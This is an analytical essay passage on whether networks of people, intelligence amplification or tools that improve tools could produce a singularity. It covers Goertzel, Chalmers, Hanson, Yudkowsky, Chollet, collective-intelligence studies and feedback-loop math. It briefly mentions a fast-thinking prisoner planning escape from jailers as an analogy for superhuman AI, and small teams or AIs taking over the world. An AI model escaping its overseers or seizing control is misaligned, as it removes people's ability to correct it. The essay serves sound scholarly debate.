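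Brin's division of labor has a further problem. If the computer does all the reasoning and the person supplies only the goals, the combination may be no more capable than the computer would be with the same goals typed in, since a few words are enough to tell a capable machine what to do. The person would then add no more than the test-taker with the hidden phone did.

Genetic enhancement would clearly change the brain itself. *SRG 4* summarizes Bostrom's view that such enhancement might eventually produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. One proposed technique, iterated embryo selection, would fit many rounds of selection into a single generation, though the resulting children would still take years to grow up.

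## Collective intelligence: whether a network of people can be a superhuman mind

In Vinge's network route to a singularity, the greater-than-human mind would be the network itself, with people and computers as its parts. Brain implants and AI assistants are meant to make individual people more capable, but in this case every user could go on thinking exactly as they do now. The argument therefore would not require tools to redesign anyone's individual mind, as long as the network could think better than its members can.

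### The global brain

In *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, an essay from about 1996, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel predicted that the World Wide Web would begin to turn into an intelligent system within years. He compared a Web page to a cluster of neurons and a link to a synapse. He expected the Web mind to be separate from people at first, and people to deal with it through their computers. Later it would absorb most people into a collective of humans and machines.

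Goertzel thought that connecting enough computers would not by itself produce a mind, because a mind needs "not only clever parts, but also clever organization". He thought a random population of intelligent programs was no more likely to become a mind than pieces of cortex wired together at random were to become a working brain. He therefore distinguished a Web on which intelligent programs run from a Web that is itself intelligent, with memory and thought processes that nobody programmed into any one part.

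Francis Heylighen works in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), he proposed that superhuman intelligence can emerge only from a self-organizing network of humans, computers and other technologies, which he called the Global Brain.

Some writers think something like this already exists. The mathematician and novelist Rudy Rucker (2010), in *Search and Emergence*, wrote that search engines and user-edited encyclopedias had produced the global mind that people once expected from AI, with hardly any AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi date the Singularity to the Industrial Revolution. Markets, bureaucracies and democracies have since let people solve problems together on an unprecedented scale.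 Farrell and Shalizi call the result an "anthology intelligence", a term they borrow from the economic historian Brad DeLong.

Vinge would not have called this a Singularity, because ordinary human minds were driving the progress. If the anthology intelligence is itself a greater-than-human mind, then people have lived with such minds for two centuries, and human affairs have changed enormously without the sudden runaway he described. Either these institutions are not minds in the sense his argument needs, or a superhuman mind is not enough to start the runaway.

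### What "waking up" could mean

Vinge never explained how anyone would know that a network had woken up, but better coordination is easier to recognize. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, give Friedrich Hayek's example of market prices. Buyers and producers don't have to understand how everyone else makes or uses a product, because the price condenses that detail into one number. A market can therefore balance supply and demand across an economy that no participant understands.

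Farrell and Shalizi point out that markets and nations have nothing one could reasonably call intentions, though people often talk about them as if they were agents. A network that had become a mind would presumably act on goals or beliefs that one could not explain just by listing those of its members.

Waking up could also mean becoming conscious. Neuroscientists developed a measure of consciousness in brains called integrated information. It is high when the parts of a system are in different states but strongly affect one another. *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction* applied it to groups, including 68 groups of four people who worked together online on tasks such as thinking of uses for a brick. This offers one way to measure how far a group is more than a collection of individuals, but a high score would not show that the group feels anything.

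A singularity doesn't require consciousness anyway. A network would only have to solve problems beyond any human, including the problem of improving itself.

Vinge also suggested that the rules for telling oneself from others might depend on the bandwidth between them. He expected strongly superhuman beings to communicate much faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge pieces of their egos. A home Internet connection may carry a hundred million bits per second, but the person using it acts on only about ten, so by Vinge's criterion people online are still separate minds.

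### Faster, larger or better

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms that a superhuman mind might take:

- **Speed superintelligence** can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- **Collective superintelligence** is a system of many lesser minds that together far outperform any present one across very general domains.
- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and far better at thinking.

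A collective superintelligence would have to far outperform the best systems that exist now, including companies and the scientific community. A large company does not meet this standard just because it can do things that none of its employees could do alone.

Vinge's "weak superhumanity" is roughly the speed form. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers and so has years to plan an escape while they have minutes. "Strong superhumanity" is closer to the quality form. To show the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life.

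A dog that thought a million times faster could do the work of a million ordinary dogs by doing each dog's share in turn. So if speed would not give it human insight, a million well-connected dogs probably would not have it either.

Vinge's example shows that speed and numbers don't help minds that can't build on one another's work. Unlike dogs, people can write down what they learn and teach it to others, and a thousand years of human life produced ideas that nobody had at the start.

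In *The Singularity*, his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers argued that speed and numbers might take us most of the way to a superhuman mind. He imagined a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses did in five years. He thought such a being would be many levels beyond us, perhaps as far as we are beyond a dog. He also agreed with the AI researcher Marcus Hutter that getting faster is hard to distinguish from getting more intelligent.

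But the real Manhattan Project had hundreds of geniuses and still took years. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so the project differs from Chalmers's imaginary being almost entirely in speed. A larger network of people adds geniuses without making any of them think faster.

### Two problems for a network

Adding more people can replace better thinking on some problems more than on others. Suppose an archive wants to transcribe a million handwritten pages, and each page takes five minutes. One person would need about 83,000 hours, or about 42 years of full-time work. A thousand people could finish in just over two weeks without anyone being more intelligent, because the thousandth volunteer transcribes as many pages as the first.

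Removing two diagonally opposite corners from a chessboard leaves 62 squares. A thousand people could spend years trying to cover them with 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, and fail every time without proving that the next attempt would fail too.

The solution takes one idea. Each domino covers one black square and one white square, so 31 dominoes cover 31 of each color. Opposite corners are the same color, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other, which no arrangement of dominoes can cover.

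More people do help here, but in a different way. Suppose each person independently has a 1% chance of thinking of the colors. The chance that at least one of n people does is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 people and over 99% for 500. Once one person has the idea, the others can check it in a minute. A network can therefore be much better at finding insights than a typical member. But if each person's chance is zero, the network's chance is also zero, however many people join.

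Besides combining its members' efforts, a network can improve their thinking, which raises each person's chance of solving a problem. Mathematicians learn from other people to look for quantities that stay the same whatever move one makes, and somebody with that habit is much more likely to think of counting colors. Premise 3 requires this kind of learned procedure.

Nobody knows how many important problems have solutions that no human could think of, even with the best methods and everybody else's notes. A network could still solve such a problem if somebody found a way to divide it into steps that people can manage. If nobody can, solving it will take a better mind. Bostrom thought that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually build the other two, so a large enough network might build such a mind, most likely an AI.

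### What studies of groups have found

Psychologists have studied much smaller groups to see whether they have a general level of ability, as individuals do. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists extract a single factor from these correlations, called general intelligence, which accounts for much of the difference between people's scores.

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for a similar factor in 699 people working in groups of two to five. Studies of this kind use tasks such as brainstorming, visual puzzles and planning a shopping trip. In their first study, of 40 groups, one factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores and correlated at 0.52 with how well the groups then played computer checkers. In their second, of 152 groups, the factor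 accounted for 44% of the variation but correlated at only 0.28 with performance on an architectural design task. Squaring the correlations shows that the factor explained about 27% of the differences between groups at checkers and 8% at design.

The members' average intelligence was only weakly related to the factor. Groups did better when their members took more equal turns in conversation and scored well on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* notes that many people score near the maximum on that test, so it may not distinguish well between them.

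In *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (2017), Credé and Howardson reanalyzed six samples totaling 487 groups and concluded that the data did not support a general factor that explains much of the variation in group performance across a wide range of tasks. In the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017), Credé argued that leadership, communication and decision-making all affect how a team performs, and that no single factor could capture them.

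The largest analysis favors Woolley's view. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It found strong support for a general factor of collective intelligence, which also predicted performance on other tasks. How a group worked together was about twice as important as its members' individual skill for predicting its collective intelligence.

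Woolley was one of Riedl's co-authors, and this matters more than it usually would. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, found that every attempt to reproduce the factor by Woolley and her associates had succeeded, while every attempt by independent researchers had partly or completely failed. About 80% of the studies they reviewed were too small to detect the relevant correlations reliably. They also compared how well the group factor and the members' average IQ predicted performance on separate tasks:

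| Predictor of group performance | Average correlation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Group factor | 0.26 | 857 groups in eight samples |
| Members' average IQ | 0.06 | 366 groups in five of those samples |
| Members' average IQ | 0.28 | Three earlier meta-analyses |

In the studies of collective intelligence, the group factor predicts a group's performance better than its members' average IQ does. But earlier meta-analyses of other kinds of teams and tasks found that average IQ predicts performance about as well as the group factor does in these studies. It would therefore be rash to conclude that the members' own intelligence hardly matters.

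Later work has not settled the dispute. *High-performing teams*, an independent test, found that collective intelligence was not significantly linked to turn-taking, reading emotions or the proportion of women in the group. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) reanalyzed the 22 studies and now favor a hierarchical model with three factors, which they interpret as collective memory, attention and reasoning.

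The evidence on online groups, which matter most for a global brain, is also mixed. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* found a factor that accounted for 41% of the variation among groups that communicated only by text, compared with 49% among groups that met in person. Barlow's *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups* reported that performance depended more on the task and how the group communicated than on its members' intelligence.

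Even if Woolley and Riedl are right, their factor measures how groups differ from one another. Some groups could be consistently better than others even if every group did worse than its best member would have done alone. The groups also had only a few members and usually worked together for an hour or two. These studies give some support to Goertzel's view that organization matters as well as clever parts, but almost no evidence that a network of millions could be superhuman.

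### Heylighen's objection and Chalmers's answer

In his 2012 paper, Heylighen criticized Chalmers's argument that AI would lead to an intelligence explosion. He argued that no closed system, such as a brain in a vat, could become superintelligent by improving itself, because intelligence depends on a constant, rich exchange with the outside world through the senses and movement. A singularity would therefore have to be extended, embedded and embodied, meaning that it would use tools, respond to its surroundings and have some kind of body. Heylighen concluded that it would arise from the whole network of people and machines rather than from a single AI.

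Chalmers answered that if embodiment and culture are essential to intelligence, "AI can simply build them in". Engineers could put an AI in a robot body among other intelligent systems, or simulate a brain together with its physical and cultural environment. The simulation would take more computing power but would leave his argument otherwise unchanged.

Heylighen had also suggested that an AI's improvement would slow down and level off if it had no values. Chalmers replied that Heylighen's only stated reason was that values require a rich environment, so the argument would not apply to an AI that had one.

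Chalmers has the stronger argument. Heylighen's premises support the claim that an intelligent machine needs a world to act in and others to learn from, but they do not show that the others must be human. Still, "simply" is too optimistic, because human culture is the work of billions of people over thousands of years, and a robot that learns by handling real objects can't learn any faster than the objects move. Heylighen's argument gives a possible reason to expect a slower intelligence explosion, but no reason to think the explosion would need people.

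The Global Brain would also have to improve quickly. Chalmers discussed the speed of such improvement in his reply to another commentator, Robin Hanson, who had argued that rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce vast intelligence without any AI. Scores have been rising by about three points per decade, which Chalmers calculated would add 90 points in 300 years. That would be a great change, but far less than the difference between a mouse and a human, his standard for superintelligence. He thought culture might be more powerful. But Hanson had observed that human communities took about 100,000 years to make a gain as large as that difference, and Chalmers saw no argument for expecting them to do it again within centuries.

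### AI as part of the network

A supporter of the Global Brain could answer that AI will provide the extra speed. One version of this idea treats AI models as a new way of connecting people. Farrell and colleagues compare large models to writing, markets and bureaucracies, because the models summarize and reorganize what vast numbers of people have written. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter indirectly draws on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

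They also argued that such technologies depend on individuals who can explore the world, revise their beliefs and choose new goals. "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation," they wrote. In March 2025, they thought AI systems were still very far from being able to explore, revise beliefs and choose goals in this way. On this view, the network needs people to supply the new ideas that models pass on.

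One of the four, the sociologist James Evans, has since given machines a much larger role. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) describe AI agents that copy themselves, give the copies different tasks and combine the results. They expect billions of people to interact with hundreds of billions of such agents, and perhaps eventually trillions. They reject the idea of a singularity in which one enormous mind improves itself, and cite Vinge as a source of that idea. But Vinge had listed networks among his routes to superhuman intelligence, and expected a strongly superhuman mind to be a society of capable parts.

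Their main historical argument is that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds, not from better individual brains. Primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups, language let knowledge accumulate over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the economy, and Evans and colleagues say the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was".

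This is true of the scribe, but whoever designed the accounts may have understood them well. The history also leaves out the biological changes that made language possible. It supports the claim that social organization can greatly increase what minds achieve, but not that it is the only way to do so.

Evans's team also point to their own experiments on reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. These models produce something like a debate between different points of view, with questions and corrections, although nobody had trained them to do it. When the researchers encouraged this kind of conversation, the models became more accurate on hard problems. They conclude that good reasoning is a social process even within one mind.

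The same result supports Chalmers, because if one model can get the benefits of debate by arguing with itself, engineers may be able to build a useful society into a machine without any people.

Real networks of AI agents are hard to use as evidence. Evans and colleagues offer Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, as an early glimpse of what they expect. *Autoreflection* (2026) calls Moltbook "a uniquely messy corpus" and warns that on a similar site, where agents publish papers, some participants may be humans posing as agents.

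People may still add something that more AI agents would not. In the chessboard example, 500 people were almost certain to find the answer because each had an independent chance. Five hundred copies of one AI model have the same training, so they may all overlook the same idea and do little better than one copy. Farrell and colleagues note that large models tend to be least accurate in situations that were rare in their training data or entirely new. A person who has spent years on that kind of problem could help the network more than another million copies would, at least until somebody trains a model that works differently.

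## Recursive improvement: whether tools that build better tools can run away

Programmers use text editors to write better text editors, and engineers use computers to design better computers. People can therefore use one improvement to make another, as Premise 3 claims. But the process may not run away, because each round can bring a smaller gain than the last. Douglas Engelbart deliberately tried to set up such a process, and what happened to his laboratory is the closest thing there is to a test.

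### Engelbart's laboratory

Engelbart set out his plan in 1962 in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the Stanford Research Institute. By "augmenting" he meant making people better able to approach, understand and solve complicated problems, whether a problem lasted twenty minutes or twenty years. He wanted people to work in a setting where hunches and trial and error had a place beside better concepts, notation, methods and electronic equipment, rather than to have a collection of clever tricks for particular situations.

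Engelbart called what he hoped to improve the H-LAM/T system, a human together with language, artifacts, methodology and training. A computer was only one of the artifacts. In slides about the report, Nielsen (2015) uses a simpler example, pencil and paper. Hardly anyone can multiply 721,269,127 by 422,599,421 in their head, but it is easy on paper. Pencil and paper can't multiply by themselves, but they help because the person also has a notation, a method and the training to use them.

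Engelbart thought human abilities form a hierarchy, in which complicated abilities build on simpler ones. Nielsen points out that a tiny change near the bottom may therefore have large effects further up. His example is Scrivener, a program for writers that separates research notes from the draft and makes it easy to move between them. A writer with good habits could do the same by hand, but the program makes the habit hard to avoid, and Nielsen thinks this improves the whole writing process.

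Engelbart also suggested why computers might matter more than earlier tools. He hypothesized that the means people use to manipulate symbols outside their heads directly affect how their language and their capacity for intellectual work evolve. If so, a machine that handles symbols in new ways could lead to new ways of thinking, as well as save time on old ones.

Engelbart's team would build computer tools for building computer tools, then use them to build the next set. In 1968 he demonstrated the work to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. They saw the first public showing of a computer mouse, along with interactive text, video conferencing, email and hypertext, the linked text on which the Web later relied. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed.

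### Hanson's question

Hanson made Engelbart a test case in November 2008, in posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He began with an imaginary company called UberTool. One type of tool "aids" another if people use it to improve the other. Sometimes the aid is circular, with A aiding B, B aiding C, and C aiding A. If the circle is short and the aid is strong, all the tools can improve together very quickly. Such bursts usually run out, and Hanson counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

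Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that plans to start a burst of improvement in its tools and keep the main improvements to itself. Its costs would eventually fall so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

Hanson thought Engelbart had come closer than anyone else to trying to take over the world with tools that improve tools, though Engelbart never proposed to do so. Soon after the invention of the computer, Engelbart understood that computer tools were unusually useful for improving one another. He also knew in detail what such tools would look like, and he led a skilled team for many years. Yet the team displaced hardly anyone, and its tools did not even seem to make it radically productive at improving those tools.

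Hanson doubted that Engelbart had missed some crucial idea. Even seeing modern software demonstrated would probably not have helped Engelbart much, because building a tool also takes thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Hanson then asked why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds, or a single one, to improve itself rapidly and take over the world if UberTool could not.

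One reader answered that earlier technology was necessary for later technology but never sufficient. Factories help people build better factories, but people also need coal, iron, workers and engineers. The mouse made later work on computers faster, but it could not write Windows XP by itself. The reader thought a self-improving AI would need only itself. Hanson asked why it would be so much more autonomous than a team of people improving their own tools. This is a reasonable challenge, since an AI also needs chips and electricity, but unlike a mouse, it can do its own design work.

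Yudkowsky put most weight on what he called recursivity, which is how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for its next round or changes its own structure. He thought recursivity and the advantage that early wins give in later rounds explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. Hanson was not sure he understood the concept and did not see why AIs would accumulate advantages faster than human teams.

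Engelbart's failure to dominate the computer industry is only weak evidence about whether tool improvement can run away. His team was small, lost its funding and had to use 1960s computers. Hanson's remark about the team's productivity is more relevant, because a strong feedback loop should have made the team noticeably faster at toolmaking long before it could threaten other companies. But Hanson gave no measurements, so his remark is only an impression.

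### How much a loop adds up to

The multiplication factor, k, makes it possible to say what a weak loop would look like. Suppose a new tool gives people a first gain of *g*, and each unit of gain leads to k further units on the next round. The total is

S = g + kg + k²g + k³g + …

Multiplying every term by k gives

kS = kg + k²g + k³g + …

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves S − kS = g, so

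S = g / (1 − k)

The formula works only if k is below 1. Otherwise the terms do not shrink, and the total has no limit.

| k | Total from a first gain of 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.9994 | about 1,667 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

The last two rows come close to describing the Chicago pile. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) recounts how the physicist Enrico Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium and graphite. During the experiment, his team withdrew a control rod in stages. At each stage before the last, the radiation rose and then leveled off because k was still below 1. At the last stage, it kept rising. Yudkowsky stresses how much the outcome depends on whether k is 0.9994 or 1.0006. Someone who judged the 57th layer by the previous 56 would have expected the radiation to level off again.

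His example of a loop that levels off is the compiler that runs on its own code. Normally this helps only once, because the faster version looks for the same improvements and finds the same ones. Yudkowsky therefore imagined a compiler that never has time to search for every possible improvement. If it makes itself 20% faster, it can search 20% more on the next run. Making the unrealistic assumption that 20% more searching finds 20% more improvement, he got these results:

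- After the first run, the compiler is 20% faster than the original.
- The second run adds a fifth of 20%, or 4%, for a total of 24%.
- The third adds a fifth of 4%, or 0.8%, for a total of 24.8%.

Here g is 20% and k is 0.2, so the total cannot exceed 20% / (1 − 0.2), which is 25%. The compiler improves its ability to improve itself, but after a few runs hardly anyone would notice the further gains.

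Tools do not have a fixed k. Each discovery is different, as Yudkowsky points out, and there is no common unit for counting how many it takes to produce another. A programmer, for example, cannot make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. A new tool may also change how useful the next one will be, so k can rise or fall as the process goes on. In a pile, the arrangement of the bricks determines k, and the neutrons do not rearrange the bricks.

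### Why a tool's k might be low

Yudkowsky thought k was far below 1 for Engelbart's tools because most of the work of thinking happens where the tools cannot help. People notice the words they write, but not the mental processes that produce a good sentence or argument. Engelbart was right that cutting and pasting on a screen would be better than using a typewriter. But if he overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the work of writing was struggling with the typewriter, he would have expected the computer to make writers 20% more productive instead of the actual 2%.

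The same applies to people who design computers. A computer may help someone do 20% more office work but make them only 2% better at inventing new uses for computers. Only the 2% contributes to the next round of improvement. If every 20% gain led to just 2% more, k would be 0.1 and the total gain would be about 22%.

Tools may miss other parts of the work too. Nielsen thinks Engelbart treated problem-solving as a matter of handling information and so neglected emotion. People deeply committed to a problem often do better with bad tools than people who don't much care do with excellent ones. Organizations also waste what tools could give them. Yudkowsky cites a story in which 43 people had a say in the Windows Vista shutdown menu. They argued for more than a year and produced a couple of hundred lines of code and an unimpressive menu. He argued that designers like Engelbart are rare and that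 no software had yet turned an average user into one.

His other reason for a low k is that the group is small. Suppose UberTool creates only 1% of the technical progress it uses and gets the rest from outside. If its own researchers become 50% more productive, they supply 1.5 units of progress instead of 1, while the outside world still supplies 99. The total rises from 100 to 100.5, a gain of only 0.5%. Yudkowsky thought ordinary variation could easily swamp so small an advantage, especially since companies and universities often hinder their own scientists by far more than that. UberTool could sell its tools at a profit, but it could not leave the rest of the world behind.

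This is a good argument against UberTool but not against tools in general. If everybody uses the new tools, all 100 units of progress come from people who have them, and the 50% gain stays 50%. The argument about hidden work, by contrast, applies equally to one laboratory and to the whole world.

Hanson thought Yudkowsky had badly underestimated computers. In the post with the compiler example, Yudkowsky had put their advantage for various sorts of problems at about 10%. Hanson asked whether he really believed that a modern office worker was only 10% more productive than one with the tools of the 1950s, "even at the task of creating better computer tools". Yudkowsky replied that 10% was a generous estimate of computers' value as a way of raising intelligence. They had obviously made some tasks, such as difficult integrals, much faster, but he thought the important part of the gain was the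 part people could reinvest in making better tools. He noted that some programmers still preferred Emacs, a text editor usable without a mouse, and doubted that computer science would be very far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

Readers also disagreed about whether computers made people more productive at work. One, who had worked in an office, guessed that the staff were only about a third as productive as their grandparents' generation. This reader said the staff used computers to generate many approximate solutions and chose one for political reasons, whereas their grandparents would have worked out a single correct solution. Another pointed out that engineers could not place two billion transistors on the next processor without current processors.

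The transistor example is better evidence than the mouse of how much computers help toolmaking, and it suggests they contribute far more than 10%. But a tool can be indispensable and still have a low k. Most people could not do long multiplication without pencil and paper, but a better pencil would add almost nothing. To estimate k for computers, someone would have to measure how much a somewhat better computer improves the design of the next one, when that design also requires new factories and thousands of engineers.

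### People and machines as one system

The reader who mentioned transistors thought Engelbart had more or less succeeded, since computers, the Internet and search engines were the ultimate UberTool, though others had helped build it. The reader argued that if humanity and its networks are seen as a single mind, that mind is already exploding. Another reader described people and machines as a partnership in which each generation builds the next. On this view, superintelligent machines would be the latest step in a long-running technological explosion.

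Yudkowsky agreed that the mouse had spread around the world and that Engelbart had therefore achieved a good part of what he set out to do, but he thought its effects had been broad and slow, and had blended into ordinary economic growth. Treating people and machines as one system deals with the 1% problem, because no part of their progress then comes from outside, but it does not speed up the hidden part of human thinking.

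Yudkowsky also accepted that, compared with the rest of the living world, humanity was in a "FOOM", the debaters' word for a sudden runaway. But he wanted to keep the word for things that go very fast relative to the person using it. One reader objected that, by that definition, a FOOM would always lie about a dozen doublings ahead for anyone speeding up along with it. Another replied that this was little comfort, because people might not be the ones speeding up.

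If amplified humans' thinking kept pace with their tools, the process might never seem to them to run away, even if their great-grandparents would have found it incomprehensible. Doubling times are a better guide than how fast progress feels, because they are the same for every observer.

### Chalmers's argument applied to tools

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), Chalmers turned Good's argument into a more careful one. Thorstad names him among the philosophers who have defended the singularity hypothesis at length. Leaving out his qualifications about disasters and deliberate choices that might stop the process, the argument is:

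1. There will be AI of at least human level.
2. If there is such an AI, there will soon be one more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is an AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon be one far more intelligent still.
4. Therefore, there will be an AI far more intelligent than any human.

The second step requires what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human intelligence, but it is not extendible, because parents cannot have more intelligent children by getting better at it. Programming probably is extendible, because programmers who can write an AI as intelligent as they are can probably improve the program to make it more intelligent.

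The third step requires the proportionality thesis, which holds that each gain in intelligence yields an equal gain in the next system. If so, the gains compound, and enough rounds can produce an increase in intelligence of any size. Chalmers recognized that diminishing returns could prevent this. If a 10% gain led to a 5% gain, and that led to a 2.5% gain, the process would soon level off, as the compiler does.

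Tools seem to pass the first test. People build them by methods that they can improve, and text editors and search engines have no obvious final version. But in an argument about amplification, the system that has to become more intelligent is a person together with their tools. The person still comes from ordinary reproduction and years of education, so only the tools are produced by an extendible method.

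This makes the proportionality thesis hard to satisfy. Suppose that designing a new tool takes 90 hours of thinking and 10 hours of drawing, typing and calculating, and that each generation of tools halves the time needed for the second kind of work.

| Generation | Thinking | Other work | Total | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 hours | 10 hours | 100 hours | – |
| First | 90 hours | 5 hours | 95 hours | 5.3% |
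| Second | 90 hours | 2.5 hours | 92.5 hours | 2.7% |
| Third | 90 hours | 1.25 hours | 91.25 hours | 1.4% |

Each tool is twice as good as the last, but it gives the toolmaker only about half the gain that the last one did. Even a tool that did its share of the work instantly would leave 90 hours of thinking, so the toolmaker could never become more than about 11% faster.

Engelbart would presumably have rejected the division between thinking and other work. Pencil and paper let people multiply nine-digit numbers, which they otherwise could not do, partly by giving them a different way to think about the problem. That is a bigger change than making the multiplication 11% faster. A better notation or design method might likewise reduce the 90 hours. If each new generation of tools took over part of the thinking that earlier tools had left to people, the gain would not be limited to 11%.

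Toolmakers would then have to keep finding more parts of the work to hand over. As the human part shrank, the system would come closer to one that designs its own successor without human help. Tools could therefore satisfy the proportionality thesis for a long time, but perhaps only by gradually becoming the machine Good and Chalmers had in mind. To avoid this, people would have to get better at the remaining thinking by learning better procedures. The scientific method shows that they can, but there is no evidence that each such procedure makes the next proportionately easier to discover.

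### Chollet and Chiang: civilization as the self-improver

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He thought that most human problem-solving ability lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics, science and the Internet. "We are our tools", he wrote, describing individual brains as modules in a much larger system. This system already improves itself, because people use its tools to make better ones. They have done so for thousands of years without an explosion, and they now use these tools to improve AI. Chollet expected AI to join the process without changing its character.

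He gave several other examples of self-reinforcing loops. Better manufacturing robots can make better robots, a larger empire can conquer more territory, and a richer investor can earn more money. In each case, he argued, the process is eventually held back because parts that have not improved become bottlenecks or opposing forces grow. He thought science showed the same pattern. As knowledge expands, researchers must train longer and specialize more narrowly, and he judged that physics had made no more progress from 1950 to 2000 than from 1900 to 1950.

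The science fiction writer Ted Chiang came to a similar conclusion in "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter" (*The New Yorker*, 2021). Olsen reports in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* that Chiang finds the idea of an intelligence explosion less plausible the more closely one examines its assumptions. Chiang accepts that recursive improvement happens, but in human civilization as a whole rather than in individuals. *Until Its Time Comes*, a critical response, mostly accepts this point and compares it to the saying about standing on the shoulders of giants.

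Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish "intelligence", an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, including with artifacts. Chollet tends to combine the two. Jebari and Lundborg hold that human intelligence has not changed much. In their terms, the loop that Chollet and Chiang describe has mainly improved techne.

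Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He agreed that the world is full of feedback loops but thought this was little evidence of how fast a new one would go. In a nuclear weapon, for example, neutrons release more neutrons, and the reaction finishes before a person could react. He argued that civilization's self-improvement doesn't show that a self-improving AI would be harmless, just as managing nuclear weapons doesn't show that people could manage a supernova.

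Chollet had also claimed that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine AI researchers whose minds ran a thousand times faster inside a virtual world, where they could use computers but could not do new experiments in physics or biology. They would have to wait for their programs to run, so progress might speed up by a factor of only 50, but Yudkowsky argued that this would still make the speed of human thought a bottleneck. He guessed that giving today's researchers processors a thousand times as fast would speed up progress by a factor of 5 at most.

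These factors are guesses, but the reasoning is sound. If the two changes had no effect on each other, faster minds would help ten times as much as faster machines. This counts against the idea that ordinary tools will produce runaway improvement, because they make the machines faster without changing the minds.

Yudkowsky used a chess match to argue that adding more people is no substitute. In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat thousands of people who were led by four chess masters and coordinated their moves in an online forum. Yudkowsky blamed their loss on the slowness of human speech, which separates brains that might otherwise work as one. He added that an AI could have a fast, continuous connection to its own tools. But this was only one game, and the crowd had to agree on every move, which scientists usually don't have to do.

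Chollet's claim that self-improving systems make only linear progress is the weakest part of his essay. Yudkowsky replied that a graph of world economic output over almost any period refutes it. Such a graph does show that a complex system can grow exponentially, but output depends on population and capital as well as problem-solving ability, so we can't infer from it how fast that ability has grown. Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet that science had progressed about linearly in recent history, but he blamed human bureaucracies.

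Whether progress is linear or exponential can depend on how it is measured. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. Ratings are logarithmic. Gains of 400, 800 and 1,200 points multiply a player's expected odds of winning against the same opponent by 10, 100 and 1,000, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds.

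Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree less about human tools than their exchange suggests. Both believe that people have long used tools to make better tools, and neither thinks this has caused an intelligence explosion. They disagree about whether a machine would be different. Yudkowsky's best arguments rely on advantages an AI might have over people, such as a faster mind, a larger brain and direct access to its own tools. Those arguments may refute Chollet's position without supporting a singularity from notebooks, networks and search engines.

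### What separates compounding from a runaway

A k above 1 does not by itself distinguish runaway growth from steady compounding much like ordinary economic growth. Suppose each generation of tools makes toolmakers 10% more capable and takes five years to develop. The first gain is 10% of the starting level, the second is 11% and the third is 12.1%. Each gain is 1.1 times the last, so k is 1.1. Ability grows without limit, but it takes about 36 years to double.

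In a runaway, the doubling time itself keeps falling. Economists often describe both cases with one equation, in which A is the level of ability and m and r are constants:

dA/dt = m·Aʳ

If r is 1, growth is exponential. With m at 2% a year, every doubling takes about 35 years. If r is 2 and A starts at 1, with the same m, the first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so A becomes infinite after 50 years. Nobody expects that to happen, since some limit would intervene, but the equation may fit for a while before it does.

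*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that equations like this treat feedback as immediate, although each round of improvement takes time. If a round can never be shorter than some fixed length, ability cannot become infinite by any given date, no matter how much each round adds. The equation's vertical curve therefore requires rounds that shrink toward zero length. Even if they don't shrink that far, ability could grow much faster than exponentially, which might be enough for a singularity in Vinge's sense.

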